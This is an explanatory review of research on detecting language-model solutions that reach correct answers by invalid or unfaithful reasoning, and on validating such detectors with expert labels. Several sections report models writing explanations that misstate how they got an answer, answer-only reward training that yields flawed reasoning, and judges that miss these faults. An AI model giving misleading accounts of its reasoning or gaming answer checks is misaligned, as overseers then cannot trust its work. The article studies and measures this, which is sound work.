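# Detecting correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, and validating the detectors

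## Correct answers, invalid reasoning, and what a detector has to measure

Large language models usually work through a problem in writing before they state an answer. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can fail to support the answer even when the answer is correct. Researchers have proposed many detectors for such solutions. Some prompt a second language model to judge the solution, and some train a process reward model to score each step. Others check the derivation with formal logic, or alter the problem or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Validating a detector requires ground truth, an independent label that marks each solution as sound or flawed. Much of the difficulty in the field arises because an answer key can show whether an answer is correct but not whether the reasoning is valid.

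### A right answer from a wrong rule

A student who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. It also turns 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4. For digits a, b and c, the method replaces (10a + b)/(10b + c) with a/c, and the two are equal only if c(9a + b) = 10ab. Both sides of that equation are 60 for 16/64, but they are 48 and 30 for 13/34. Excluding fractions in which all three digits match, there are 720 fractions of this form with digits from 1 to 9, and the method gives the right value for four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. An examiner who set one of those four and checked only the answer would give the student full marks.

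Teachers knew about this problem long before language models existed. Aberdein, in *Observations on Sick Mathematics*, uses E. A. Maxwell's 1959 term for it, the howler, "an error which leads innocently to a correct result". In one of Maxwell's examples, a boy totals a shopping bill by adding up the unit prices and ignoring the quantities, and gets 4s. 8¾d., which is correct. Aberdein attributes the fault to luck, because the boy would have had the same grounds for his total if it had been wrong, as it would have been on most other lists.

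Language models reach correct answers through several kinds of invalid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts a small model's flawed-but-correct solutions into six types. One is "numerical coincidence", illustrated by cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. The most common type was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In a "miracle step", a muddled derivation jumps to the correct expression with nothing leading up to it. Mang and colleagues then had the model answer without written reasoning. The correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. This is consistent with the model having memorised some answers, though they describe the link as correlational.

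### Validity and faithfulness

Suppose a model writes that 16/64 equals 1/4 because the sixes cancel. This reasoning is invalid because the cancellation doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier steps. The reasoning is faithful if the written steps are what led the model to 1/4, but we can't tell this from the text. The model may have cancelled the sixes to get its answer, or it may have known the value of 16/64 from its training data and written the cancellation to fit it.

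In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. It need not report every internal computation. They are inconsistent about whether a faithful explanation must also be logically sound. They write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because the model can itself reason incorrectly, but then include it among criteria they call jointly necessary. The first position is more useful because it lets validity and faithfulness vary separately, which gives four combinations.

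Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where the steps are valid and faithful. The problem requires the square root of 0.64. Researchers found activity inside the model that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64, so the written step matched something the model had computed.

The same work contains a valid but unfaithful explanation. To add 36 and 59, the model ran one internal path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add but not the one it used. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it was not strictly a chain of thought. Anthropic's evidence is limited even here, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and a person needs hours to apply it to a prompt of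 a few dozen words.

A step can be both invalid and faithful when a model has learned a bad rule, applies it, and writes down that it did. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this distinction between validity and faithfulness by comparing a judge model that penalised errors in single steps with one that assessed whether the whole chain reflected the model's reasoning. The second came closer to human annotators' faithfulness labels in 14 of 16 pairings of dataset and model. However, the labels do not fully separate faithfulness from validity, because about 58% of the unfaithful cases fall under "spurious reasoning chains", a category that includes gaps and contradictions, which are faults of validity.

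Barez and colleagues illustrate the last combination, invalid and unfaithful, with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, then adds a hypotenuse of 13 to the other two sides and reports the correct perimeter, 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the 13 came from somewhere else. How often this happens is uncertain. Barez and colleagues say that such errors appear frequently in multi-step maths problems, and cite Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. But an appendix to that paper reports that a search for such silent corrections found none, apart from cases where the models had probably seen the questions in training.

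| Written steps | Example | Can a validity metric catch it? | Can a faithfulness metric catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, faithful | Root of 0.64 by way of the root of 64 | Nothing to catch | Nothing to catch |
| Valid, unfaithful | 36 + 59 explained by carrying the 1 | No | Yes |
| Invalid, faithful | Sixes struck out of 16/64, and the model really did so | Yes | No |
| Invalid, unfaithful | Hypotenuse of 16 that becomes 13 | Yes | Yes |

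The two kinds of metric also need different evidence, because a validity metric can be computed from the written text alone and a faithfulness metric mostly cannot. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) shows why in a formal setting. Call the problem e₁, the written step e₂ and the answer e₃. In stepwise reasoning, the model computes e₃ from e₂, so changing e₂ changes the answer accordingly. In skip-step reasoning, it computes e₃ directly from e₁ and ignores e₂. When e₂ is the correct step, both models produce the same text, so the only way to tell them apart is to replace e₂ and see how the answer responds. The paper's strict definition also requires a faithful chain to contain the correct step, so under that definition the third row of the table would be empty.

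Definitions of faithfulness also differ in other ways. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes process faithfulness, the sense used above, from context faithfulness, meaning that the supplied documents support each step. Context faithfulness is much closer to validity. Metrics with the same stated aim may also disagree. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which faithfulness measures gave divergent results on the same data.

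Studies also differ on what counts as valid reasoning. If a problem asks only for |x| and a model computes x = −5 instead of 5, Mang and colleagues count the solution as flawed. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. A detector that flags the solution could therefore be right by the first standard and wrong by the second.

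### Sound steps that miss the point

Some solutions trouble examiners even though every step is valid. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of consecutive primes until a product matched. They class this as "solution hacking" because search replaced the number theory the problem was meant to exercise.

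A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so if the primes in an answer multiply to the number, the answer is correct. A validity metric should therefore pass this solution, and so should a faithfulness metric if the model really did search. A detector could flag the solution only by using information about the problem's purpose, which may not appear in the problem or the solution.

### Why the answer key cannot validate a detector

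The solutions that matter here are those with correct answers, because checking against an answer key does not reject them. The same key can't be used to test a detector on these solutions, because it labels them all "correct". Under those labels the set contains no flawed solutions, so the share of flawed solutions that the detector catches is zero divided by zero. Every flag counts as a mistake, so a detector that never flags anything gets the top score.

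Adding some solutions with wrong answers makes it possible to calculate a score but doesn't improve the test. A judge model could solve each problem itself and flag any answer that differs from its own, without using the reasoning. It might do very well on the mixed set, but it would still pass the 16/64 cancellation every time because the answer is correct.

One might hope that answer correctness at least tracks the quality of the reasoning closely enough to serve as a rough stand-in. The evidence is discouraging. Shen and colleagues' annotators labelled chains of thought from four models in logic, factual questions, mathematics and biology:

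| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 605 | 185 |
| Answer wrong | 189 | 204 |

Unfaithful chains were more common among wrong answers, but 185 of the 389 unfaithful chains, nearly half, ended in the right answer. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), two measures of unfaithfulness showed no consistently clear association with answer correctness across datasets and models. Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to the source documents still reached the correct answer. They built their test set from cases on which judge models disagreed, so this figure shows that the mismatch is common among hard cases but does not estimate its overall frequency.

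Answer labels can also get into a detector in a less obvious way. Wang and colleagues point to Math-Shepherd, a method that produces training data for process reward models. It scores a step by having a model continue from it and checking whether the continuations reach the right final answer. If a solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, nearly every continuation will end in 1/4, which is correct, so the invalid step will get a top score. A process reward model trained on such labels would learn to give that step a high score too.

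### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a better label is available for 100 solutions, all with correct answers. Careful experts have established that 20 are flawed and 80 are sound, and a detector has examined all of them.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these cells.

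| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Flawed solutions as a share of all solutions | 20/100 = 20% |
| Recall | Share of the flawed solutions that the detector flags | 14/20 = 70% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of the sound solutions that the detector flags | 8/80 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged solutions that are truly flawed | 14/22 = 64% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the labels beyond what chance would give | 0.58 |

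Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 here. F1 does not count the 72 sound solutions that the detector correctly passed.

The detector and the experts agree on 14 + 72 = 86 of the 100 solutions, or 0.86, but some of that agreement would arise even if the detector flagged at random. The experts call 20% of solutions flawed and the detector flags 22%, so by chance they would agree on "flawed" with probability 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 and on "sound" with probability 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624, for a total of 0.668. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is (0.86 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668) = 0.58. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the experts on 80 of the 100 solutions and have a kappa of zero. In real counts from Shen and colleagues, treating a wrong answer as a flag for unfaithful reasoning gives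 68% agreement with their annotators but a kappa of 0.29.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, b. It equals recall × b divided by (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b)). Base rates differ a good deal between models. Mang and colleagues gave several leading models of 2025 32 problems, chosen because their small model had only ever solved them by flawed reasoning. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini did so in 12 of its 25. If the invented detector kept its 70% recall and 10% false-alarm rate on both models, about 53% of its flags on GPT-5's solutions would be right, and about 87% on o4-mini's. It might not keep those rates, since a stronger model's flaws may be harder to spot.

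The share of solutions that a detector flags is also not the same as the base rate. The two are close in the table, at 22% and 20%, only because the 8 false alarms nearly cancel the 6 misses. Someone who knows both error rates can recover the base rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing the result by recall minus the false-alarm rate. Here, that is (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20.

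The phrase "false positive" has two meanings here. Wang and colleagues and Mang and colleagues use it for a solution with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, because the answer check came out positive and should not have. In statistics, a false positive of a flaw detector is a sound solution that it flags. Wang and colleagues define the "false positive rate" as the share of correct-answer responses whose reasoning is flawed, which is 20% in the invented table. The detector's false positive rate in the statistical sense is 10%.

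### Where ground truth can come from

Researchers have five main substitutes for the answer key.

- Expert marks. People who know the subject read the solution and label it, sometimes step by step. This addresses validity directly. For faithfulness, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the model's internal path is unobservable, and annotators have to go by signs of it in the text.
- Planted flaws. A researcher corrupts a step in a solution and so knows where the fault lies. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests judge models on altered steps of this kind. When one judge, o4-mini, wrongly accepted an altered step, its explanation tended towards phrases like "directly follows". Planted flaws may not resemble the ones that models make unprompted.
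- Mechanical checks, in which a logic program or proof assistant tests each inference and would reject the digit-cancelling rule. Someone or something must first translate the solution into formal language, and the verdict applies to the translation.
- Altered problems. Put 13/34 in place of 16/64 and the lucky method fails. A changed answer is evidence about the method, though it does not show which step of the original was at fault.
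- Models whose reasoning is known by construction, because researchers trained them on artificial tasks with known steps or deliberately gave them a known fault. This is the most direct route to labels for faithfulness. Whether a detector that works on such a model also works on an ordinary one is a separate question.

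## Solutions marked step by step by experts

Expert marks are well suited to validating detectors that use the text of a solution, because the experts work from the same text. Nearly all of these detectors are language models, either judge models or process reward models.

### How the detectors read a solution

A judge model is a general-purpose language model prompted to check a solution. The prompts vary in how much guidance they include. Wang and colleagues gave their judges only the problem and the solution, told them to ignore minor errors that don't affect the final answer, and asked for a verdict of True or False. Mang and colleagues also gave the judge the correct answer and a description of six kinds of flaw, and asked it to explain how a flawed solution had still reached the correct answer.

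A judge asked only whether a solution is correct can reject a flawed one by objecting to a valid step, and still get credit. First-error localisation makes this harder, because the judge receives numbered steps and must return the number of the first wrong one, or −1 if there is none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) stops at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If one step gets x = 2 where x should be 3, and the next correctly doubles it to 4, an expert could mark the doubling step right because the arithmetic is valid, or wrong because it uses a false value.

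A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score. For step i, the model takes the problem and the solution up to and including that step as input, and outputs a score rᵢ between 0 and 1. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the usual training objective in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. If the label yᵢ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises the sum over steps of −[yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this sum if the step is good and about 2.30 if it is bad, so the objective penalises confident mistakes heavily.

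The meaning of a step's score depends on where the labels come from. For PRM800K, a public set of step labels on competition mathematics, people read each step and marked whether it was correct. Math-Shepherd avoids the cost of human labeling by basing each label on how often continuations from the step reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step's value is 0.75. Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step may not have a higher chance of leading to the right answer. For flawed solutions with correct answers, the more important problem is that an invalid step can also score highly if it leads to the right answer, as when cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4.

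Judging a whole solution requires combining its step scores. If the scores are 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90, taking the minimum gives 0.20 and taking the last score gives 0.90. The minimum fits the idea of validity, since one bad step is enough to invalidate an argument. The last score fits labels based on continuations, but the last step already contains the answer and leaves nothing to continue, so its score mostly reflects whether the answer is right. If a model learned these labels perfectly, its last score would pass every solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Step scores can also locate an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error, which here is the second step.

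The two kinds of detector have become less distinct, because some newer process reward models write a critique before they score a step. Older chain scores, now mainly of historical interest, relied on more mechanical comparisons. Many of the measures in ROSCOE (2022) compared the steps with the problem and with each other for similarity or contradiction. ReCEval (2023) scored steps for correctness and contribution to the answer, and ReasonEval (2024) scored them for validity and redundancy.

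### Flawed solutions at each level of difficulty

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, ProcessBench, contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing sets. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, passed an entrance test and could see a reference solution. Three annotators marked each solution, and if they disagreed, the team brought in a fourth and then a fifth. The team kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on the result, which excluded about 30% of the candidates.

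For each problem set, Zheng and colleagues picked equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect answers. The annotators' marks show what share of the solutions with correct answers were flawed.

| Problem set | Level | Correct answers marked | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
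| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Error rates rose with difficulty for all the models, and no model was notably worse than the others. The exact percentages apply to open models from 2024 and to solutions the annotators could agree on. The annotators counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Olympiad problems usually need more justification than grade-school ones, so some of the rise may come from solutions having more justification to leave out.

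Zheng and colleagues score a detector on two accuracies. The first is the share of erroneous solutions for which it identifies the right step, and the second is the share of sound solutions that it passes. Their F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, rather than of precision and recall, so a detector that does poorly on either one gets a low score. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a judge passed every sound solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B located 44.4% of the errors but passed only 6.2% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 10.9.

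| Detector | Type | F1, GSM8K | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model, labels from continuations | 47.9 | 14.2% | 73.0% | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Process reward model, labels from continuations | 50.4 | 9.6% | 45.2% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 68.2 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 44.3 |
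| GPT-4o | Judge model | 79.2 | 45.2% | 65.6% | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge model | 88.0 | 55.7% | 68.0% | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | Judge model | 93.2 | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 |

The process reward models with labels from continuations did badly, and their scores fell furthest on the hard problems. Zheng and colleagues suggest two causes. The labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations, so they may not carry over to solutions by other models. The labels also rest on the assumption that the steps before a right answer are correct, which was false more than half the time on Omni-MATH. A badly chosen threshold does not seem to be the problem, since picking the best one for Omni-MATH raised the F1 of another process reward model, Skywork-PRM-7B, only from 21.0 to 23.1.

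Human labels still helped in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a method that beat an ordinary supervised process reward model by 9.2% on ProcessBench under the same training conditions. But the best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level supervision. A model trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem of how well detectors find errors in solutions with correct answers, because ProcessBench's published accuracies pool those solutions with wrong-answer ones. Of its 2,221 erroneous solutions, 1,700 have wrong answers and only 521 have right ones. On GSM8K, just 7 of the 207 erroneous solutions have correct answers, so a detector could miss all of them and still locate 96.6% of the errors. On Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 erroneous solutions have correct answers,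 and o1-mini failed to locate about 191 of the 759 errors. Depending on how many of those misses were in correct-answer solutions, it located anywhere from about 68 (26%) to all 259 of the errors in that group. The dataset records whether each final answer is correct, so researchers could report the two groups separately.

### Repeated sampling and lucky answers

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research Asia, tested detectors more directly on solutions with correct answers. Their annotators counted such a solution as flawed if it contained any of four types of error, and the paper's examples show that these errors can be quite different.

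Llama-3.1-70B made a jump in reasoning on a competition problem. Its solution had seven steps with headings, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but it never wrote the formula, yet gave the right number. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made a logical error when finding the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| given that |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x from 0 to 1. It assumed that the polynomial equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It then checked that this polynomial meets the condition, which proves that 17 is achievable but does not rule out a larger total.

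In the example of a calculation error, the same model evaluates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.31758. The true value is about 3.847, but the problem requires only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. In the example of a conceptual error, the model misreads the definition of a tower of powers of 24 and makes the tower far too short, but the last digit is 6 at either height.

Logical errors were the most common of the four types. The calculation example also shows a problem with the marking rules. Annotators and judges could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, and the wrong decimal did not affect it. A judge that passed this solution would arguably have followed its instructions, but Wang and colleagues would count it as a miss.

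Wang and colleagues' detection benchmark has 453 solutions by four models, each selected from 256 attempts at a problem. They scored judges with the standard F1, treating flawed solutions as the positive class. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B struggled, and they judged GPT-4o's performance unsatisfactory too. They relied on human marking for the rest of the study.

They used that marking to compare automatic accuracy, which checks only answers, with manual accuracy, which also requires sound reasoning. Both generally rose as models made more attempts, but the gap between them did not close. The gap can be large enough to change how models rank. Wang and colleagues compared two small models on 90 problems from the AIME, a US competition, and had a reward model choose the best of 256 attempts. One of the small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning that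 rewarded only correct answers.

| | Correct answers | Flawed share of those | Correct and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero | 27 of 90 | 25.9% | 20 of 90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 25 of 90 | 16.0% | 21 of 90 |

Oat-Zero leads by two problems when only the final answers are marked, but trails by one when the reasoning is marked too. These differences are far too small to show which model is better, but the reversal shows that the lead on final answers may not mean much.

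The gap matters most for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Suppose a model has no sound way to solve a problem but gets the right answer in 2% of its attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, so pass@256 will almost certainly count the problem as solved. Researchers often treat pass@N as the highest accuracy that a better method of choosing among attempts could reach. Wang and colleagues found that pass@N was far above the accuracy of the chosen attempts when they checked only answers. Manual marking lowered pass@N and made the difference considerably smaller.

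Mang and colleagues saw a similar drop with a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on answer correctness. Its pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was about 58%, but fell to 26.7% when a judge model also had to accept the reasoning. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes a related argument about sampling attempts until one passes a check, such as a set of software tests. If each attempt has a 6% chance of being sound and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing anyway, 75% of the accepted attempts will be sound. More attempts raise the chance that one is accepted, but the share of accepted attempts that are sound stays at 75%.

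Flawed solutions were also longer on average than correct-answer solutions as a whole, but length is a poor detector. The flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems were shorter than those to AIME problems, even though flaws were much more common on Omni-MATH. Wang and colleagues also plotted the models' internal activations for each solution. Solutions with right and wrong answers fell into fairly distinct regions, but those that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning were scattered across both. This suggests that flawed solutions have no obvious distinguishing pattern of activations, although a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that a trained classifier would find.

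When a model thinks at length before answering, annotators must decide whether to mark the thinking, the final write-up or both. For a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the annotators marked only the write-up, which often left out details they needed. In 2 of 69 solutions with correct answers, the write-up contained an error that the thinking did not.

### Six types of flaw, and answers without reasoning

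Mang and colleagues based their taxonomy on the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to 170 problems, with four solutions per problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted the categories, and four annotators then marked the solutions and revised the list.

| Type | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Rewrites log(x²) as 2 log x without requiring x > 0, and the solution happens to be positive | 34 |
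| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 for both | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few values of n and declares a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the maximum | 18 |
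| Outcome irrelevance | Rounds too early, but the answer needs only one decimal place | 15 |

The types vary widely in seriousness. A missing condition on x may take one line to repair, while a miracle step can't be repaired, because the derivation never leads to the answer. Some coincidences are also hard to spot. In one problem, a process sends a point (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and the task is to undo it six times. The model counted each of the three moves within the process as a separate application, so it undid the process only twice. Applying the process twice returns every point to where it started, so undoing it twice gives the same answer as undoing it six times.

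Mang and colleagues probed a model for answers without written reasoning. This recovered the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Across each whole benchmark, the correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems. Random guessing would do much worse. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different guesses would include the correct one 6.4% of the time.

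Mang and colleagues consider whether the problems were easy, the answers guessable, or rough estimates good enough, and they conclude that memorisation probably contributed. The probe shows that the model could often produce the answer without the written steps. The comparison covers only different kinds of flaw, however, so it is less clear whether this ability separates flawed solutions from sound ones. Some of the candidate lists also look more like estimation than recall. For example, the list for a problem whose answer is 809 included 807, 808 and 810.

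On the 32 problems that the small model had solved only by flawed reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Pro's reasoning was flawed in 8 of its 27 correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26. These rates can't be used to estimate how often stronger models do this on ordinary problems, because the selection favoured problems where flawed reasoning can reach the correct answer.

One of the 32 problems is to find how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. A sound argument applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to each bracket to show that the product is at least 32ab, with equality only at a = 1/2 and b = 1, so there is one pair. Claude found this pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared it the only one. GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator while simplifying.

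Mang and colleagues also compared Gemini-2.5-Pro, as a judge, with human marks on 859 correct-answer solutions.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say flawed | 295 | 9 | 304 |
| Humans say sound | 93 | 462 | 555 |

They report an F1 of 0.90, with sound solutions as the positive class, and say the judge makes very few spurious accusations. As a detector of flaws, it has a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, and 24% of its flags are wrong. The recall is still impressive compared with what Wang and colleagues found for GPT-4o. However, Gemini was given the correct answer and the six categories, and it had written the first draft of those categories. That may have made the two sets of marks more similar.

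Smaller detectors did much worse in another comparison by the team. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model reached an F1 of about 0.38 and a 4-billion-parameter judge about 0.55, while a model trained to apply a marking scheme for each problem reached 0.69.

### Solution hacking

Ren and colleagues asked their experts whether a solution used the ability that the problem was meant to test. They define a solution hack as a solution with a correct answer that, at an essential step, replaces this ability with a shortcut that experts in the field would not accept. To identify one, markers ask three questions. The first is whether the shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test, since guessing an incidental value doesn't matter. The second is whether it avoids the tested ability or just uses it in an unexpected way. The third is whether the reasoning establishes the answer or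 only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

A chemistry example fits all three. A model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it is 81% metal, but never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so its solution gave no reason to choose the sulfate over the other two. The solution is also invalid in the ordinary sense.

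Ren and colleagues write that the study's main example, a search for six consecutive primes with a given product, satisfies all three criteria, on the grounds that the search verifies only that the primes match the product. But if the model tested the six numbers for primality correctly, a match settles the problem, since factorisation into primes is unique. The solution may well skip the number theory that the problem was testing, which would satisfy the first two criteria, but it would not satisfy the third. Ren and colleagues also accept candidate testing when it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. The check here is conclusive, so the verdict depends only on which methods the examiner meant to allow.

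"Solution hacking" therefore covers both invalid arguments and valid ones that bypass the intended reasoning. The invalid ones are probably more common. In mathematics, guessed formulas and guessed answers made up 69% of the hacks that the study's judges found, while numerical search and enumeration made up only 16%. In one typical case, a model stated a formula for the longest tour through evenly spaced points on a circle, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it to 1,038. Guessed formulas dominated in physics and guessed answers in chemistry.

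For ground truth, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs mark 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 100 each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts did not know how an earlier automatic judge had rated the solutions. One expert marked each solution and later reviewed the mark. The experts called 35.2% of the solutions hacks, but this isn't a prevalence estimate, because the team chose extra solutions that the earlier judge had flagged.

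The team's final detector is a majority vote of the same three models acting as judges. They receive the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A model doesn't vote on its own solutions, so the other two must both vote to flag one. The panel's verdicts matched the experts' 75.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a detector that flagged nothing.

| Subject | Hacks, according to experts | Agreement if everything is called clean | Panel's agreement | Panel's recall |
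|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.9% | 54.1% | 79.6% | 76% |
| Physics | 26.5% | 73.5% | 81.6% | 58% |
| Chemistry | 33.0% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 44% |
| All | 35.2% | 64.8% | 75.4% | 61% |

Overall, the panel missed 40 of 103 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, a kappa of about 0.45. In chemistry, it did slightly worse than a detector that never flags anything.

Ren and colleagues trace many of the misses to judges that could not or did not redo the work. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this without checking, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. That error came from the earlier single judge, but better prompting would not have fixed all such cases, because some required the judge to calculate the properties of rival compounds or to check whether a physical law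 applied.

Ren and colleagues used this panel to evaluate eleven models on contest problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They propose derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all problems that a model answers correctly without a hack. It equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the hacked share of correct answers. For GPT-5.5, this is 48.1% × (1 − 0.21), or 38.0%.

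| Model | Accuracy | Hacked share of correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
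| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves Kimi-K3 and Gemini above GPT-5.5. Ren and colleagues say that the hacked share grows steeply as models get weaker, but this holds mostly for the bottom two models. GPT-5.2 has less than half the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and a slightly lower hacked share.

The voting rule also favours the three models on the panel, since flagging their solutions takes two votes out of two, while flagging any other model's takes two out of three. This advantage probably doesn't explain Gemini's low figure. Ren and colleagues also used a single outside judge to compare successive versions of each model, and it gave a hack rate of 13.4% over all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, close to the panel's 14.1%. In the same comparison, hack rates fell with each new version of GPT and Gemini.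 Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

The study's main hack rates are 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, even though the study defines a hack as having a correct answer. They therefore can't be compared with ProcessBench's percentages, which count only correct answers. The mix of models also differs, because the study gave the textbook problems only to leading models and the harder ones to all eleven. When only the strongest version from each family is counted, the two higher rates fall to 16.1% and 26.3%, still far above the textbook rate. Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, but whether they are depends on how one corrects for the panel's mistakes.

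Hack rates depend on more than difficulty. PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems, had a hack rate of only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a formula is harder to guess and check than a whole number.

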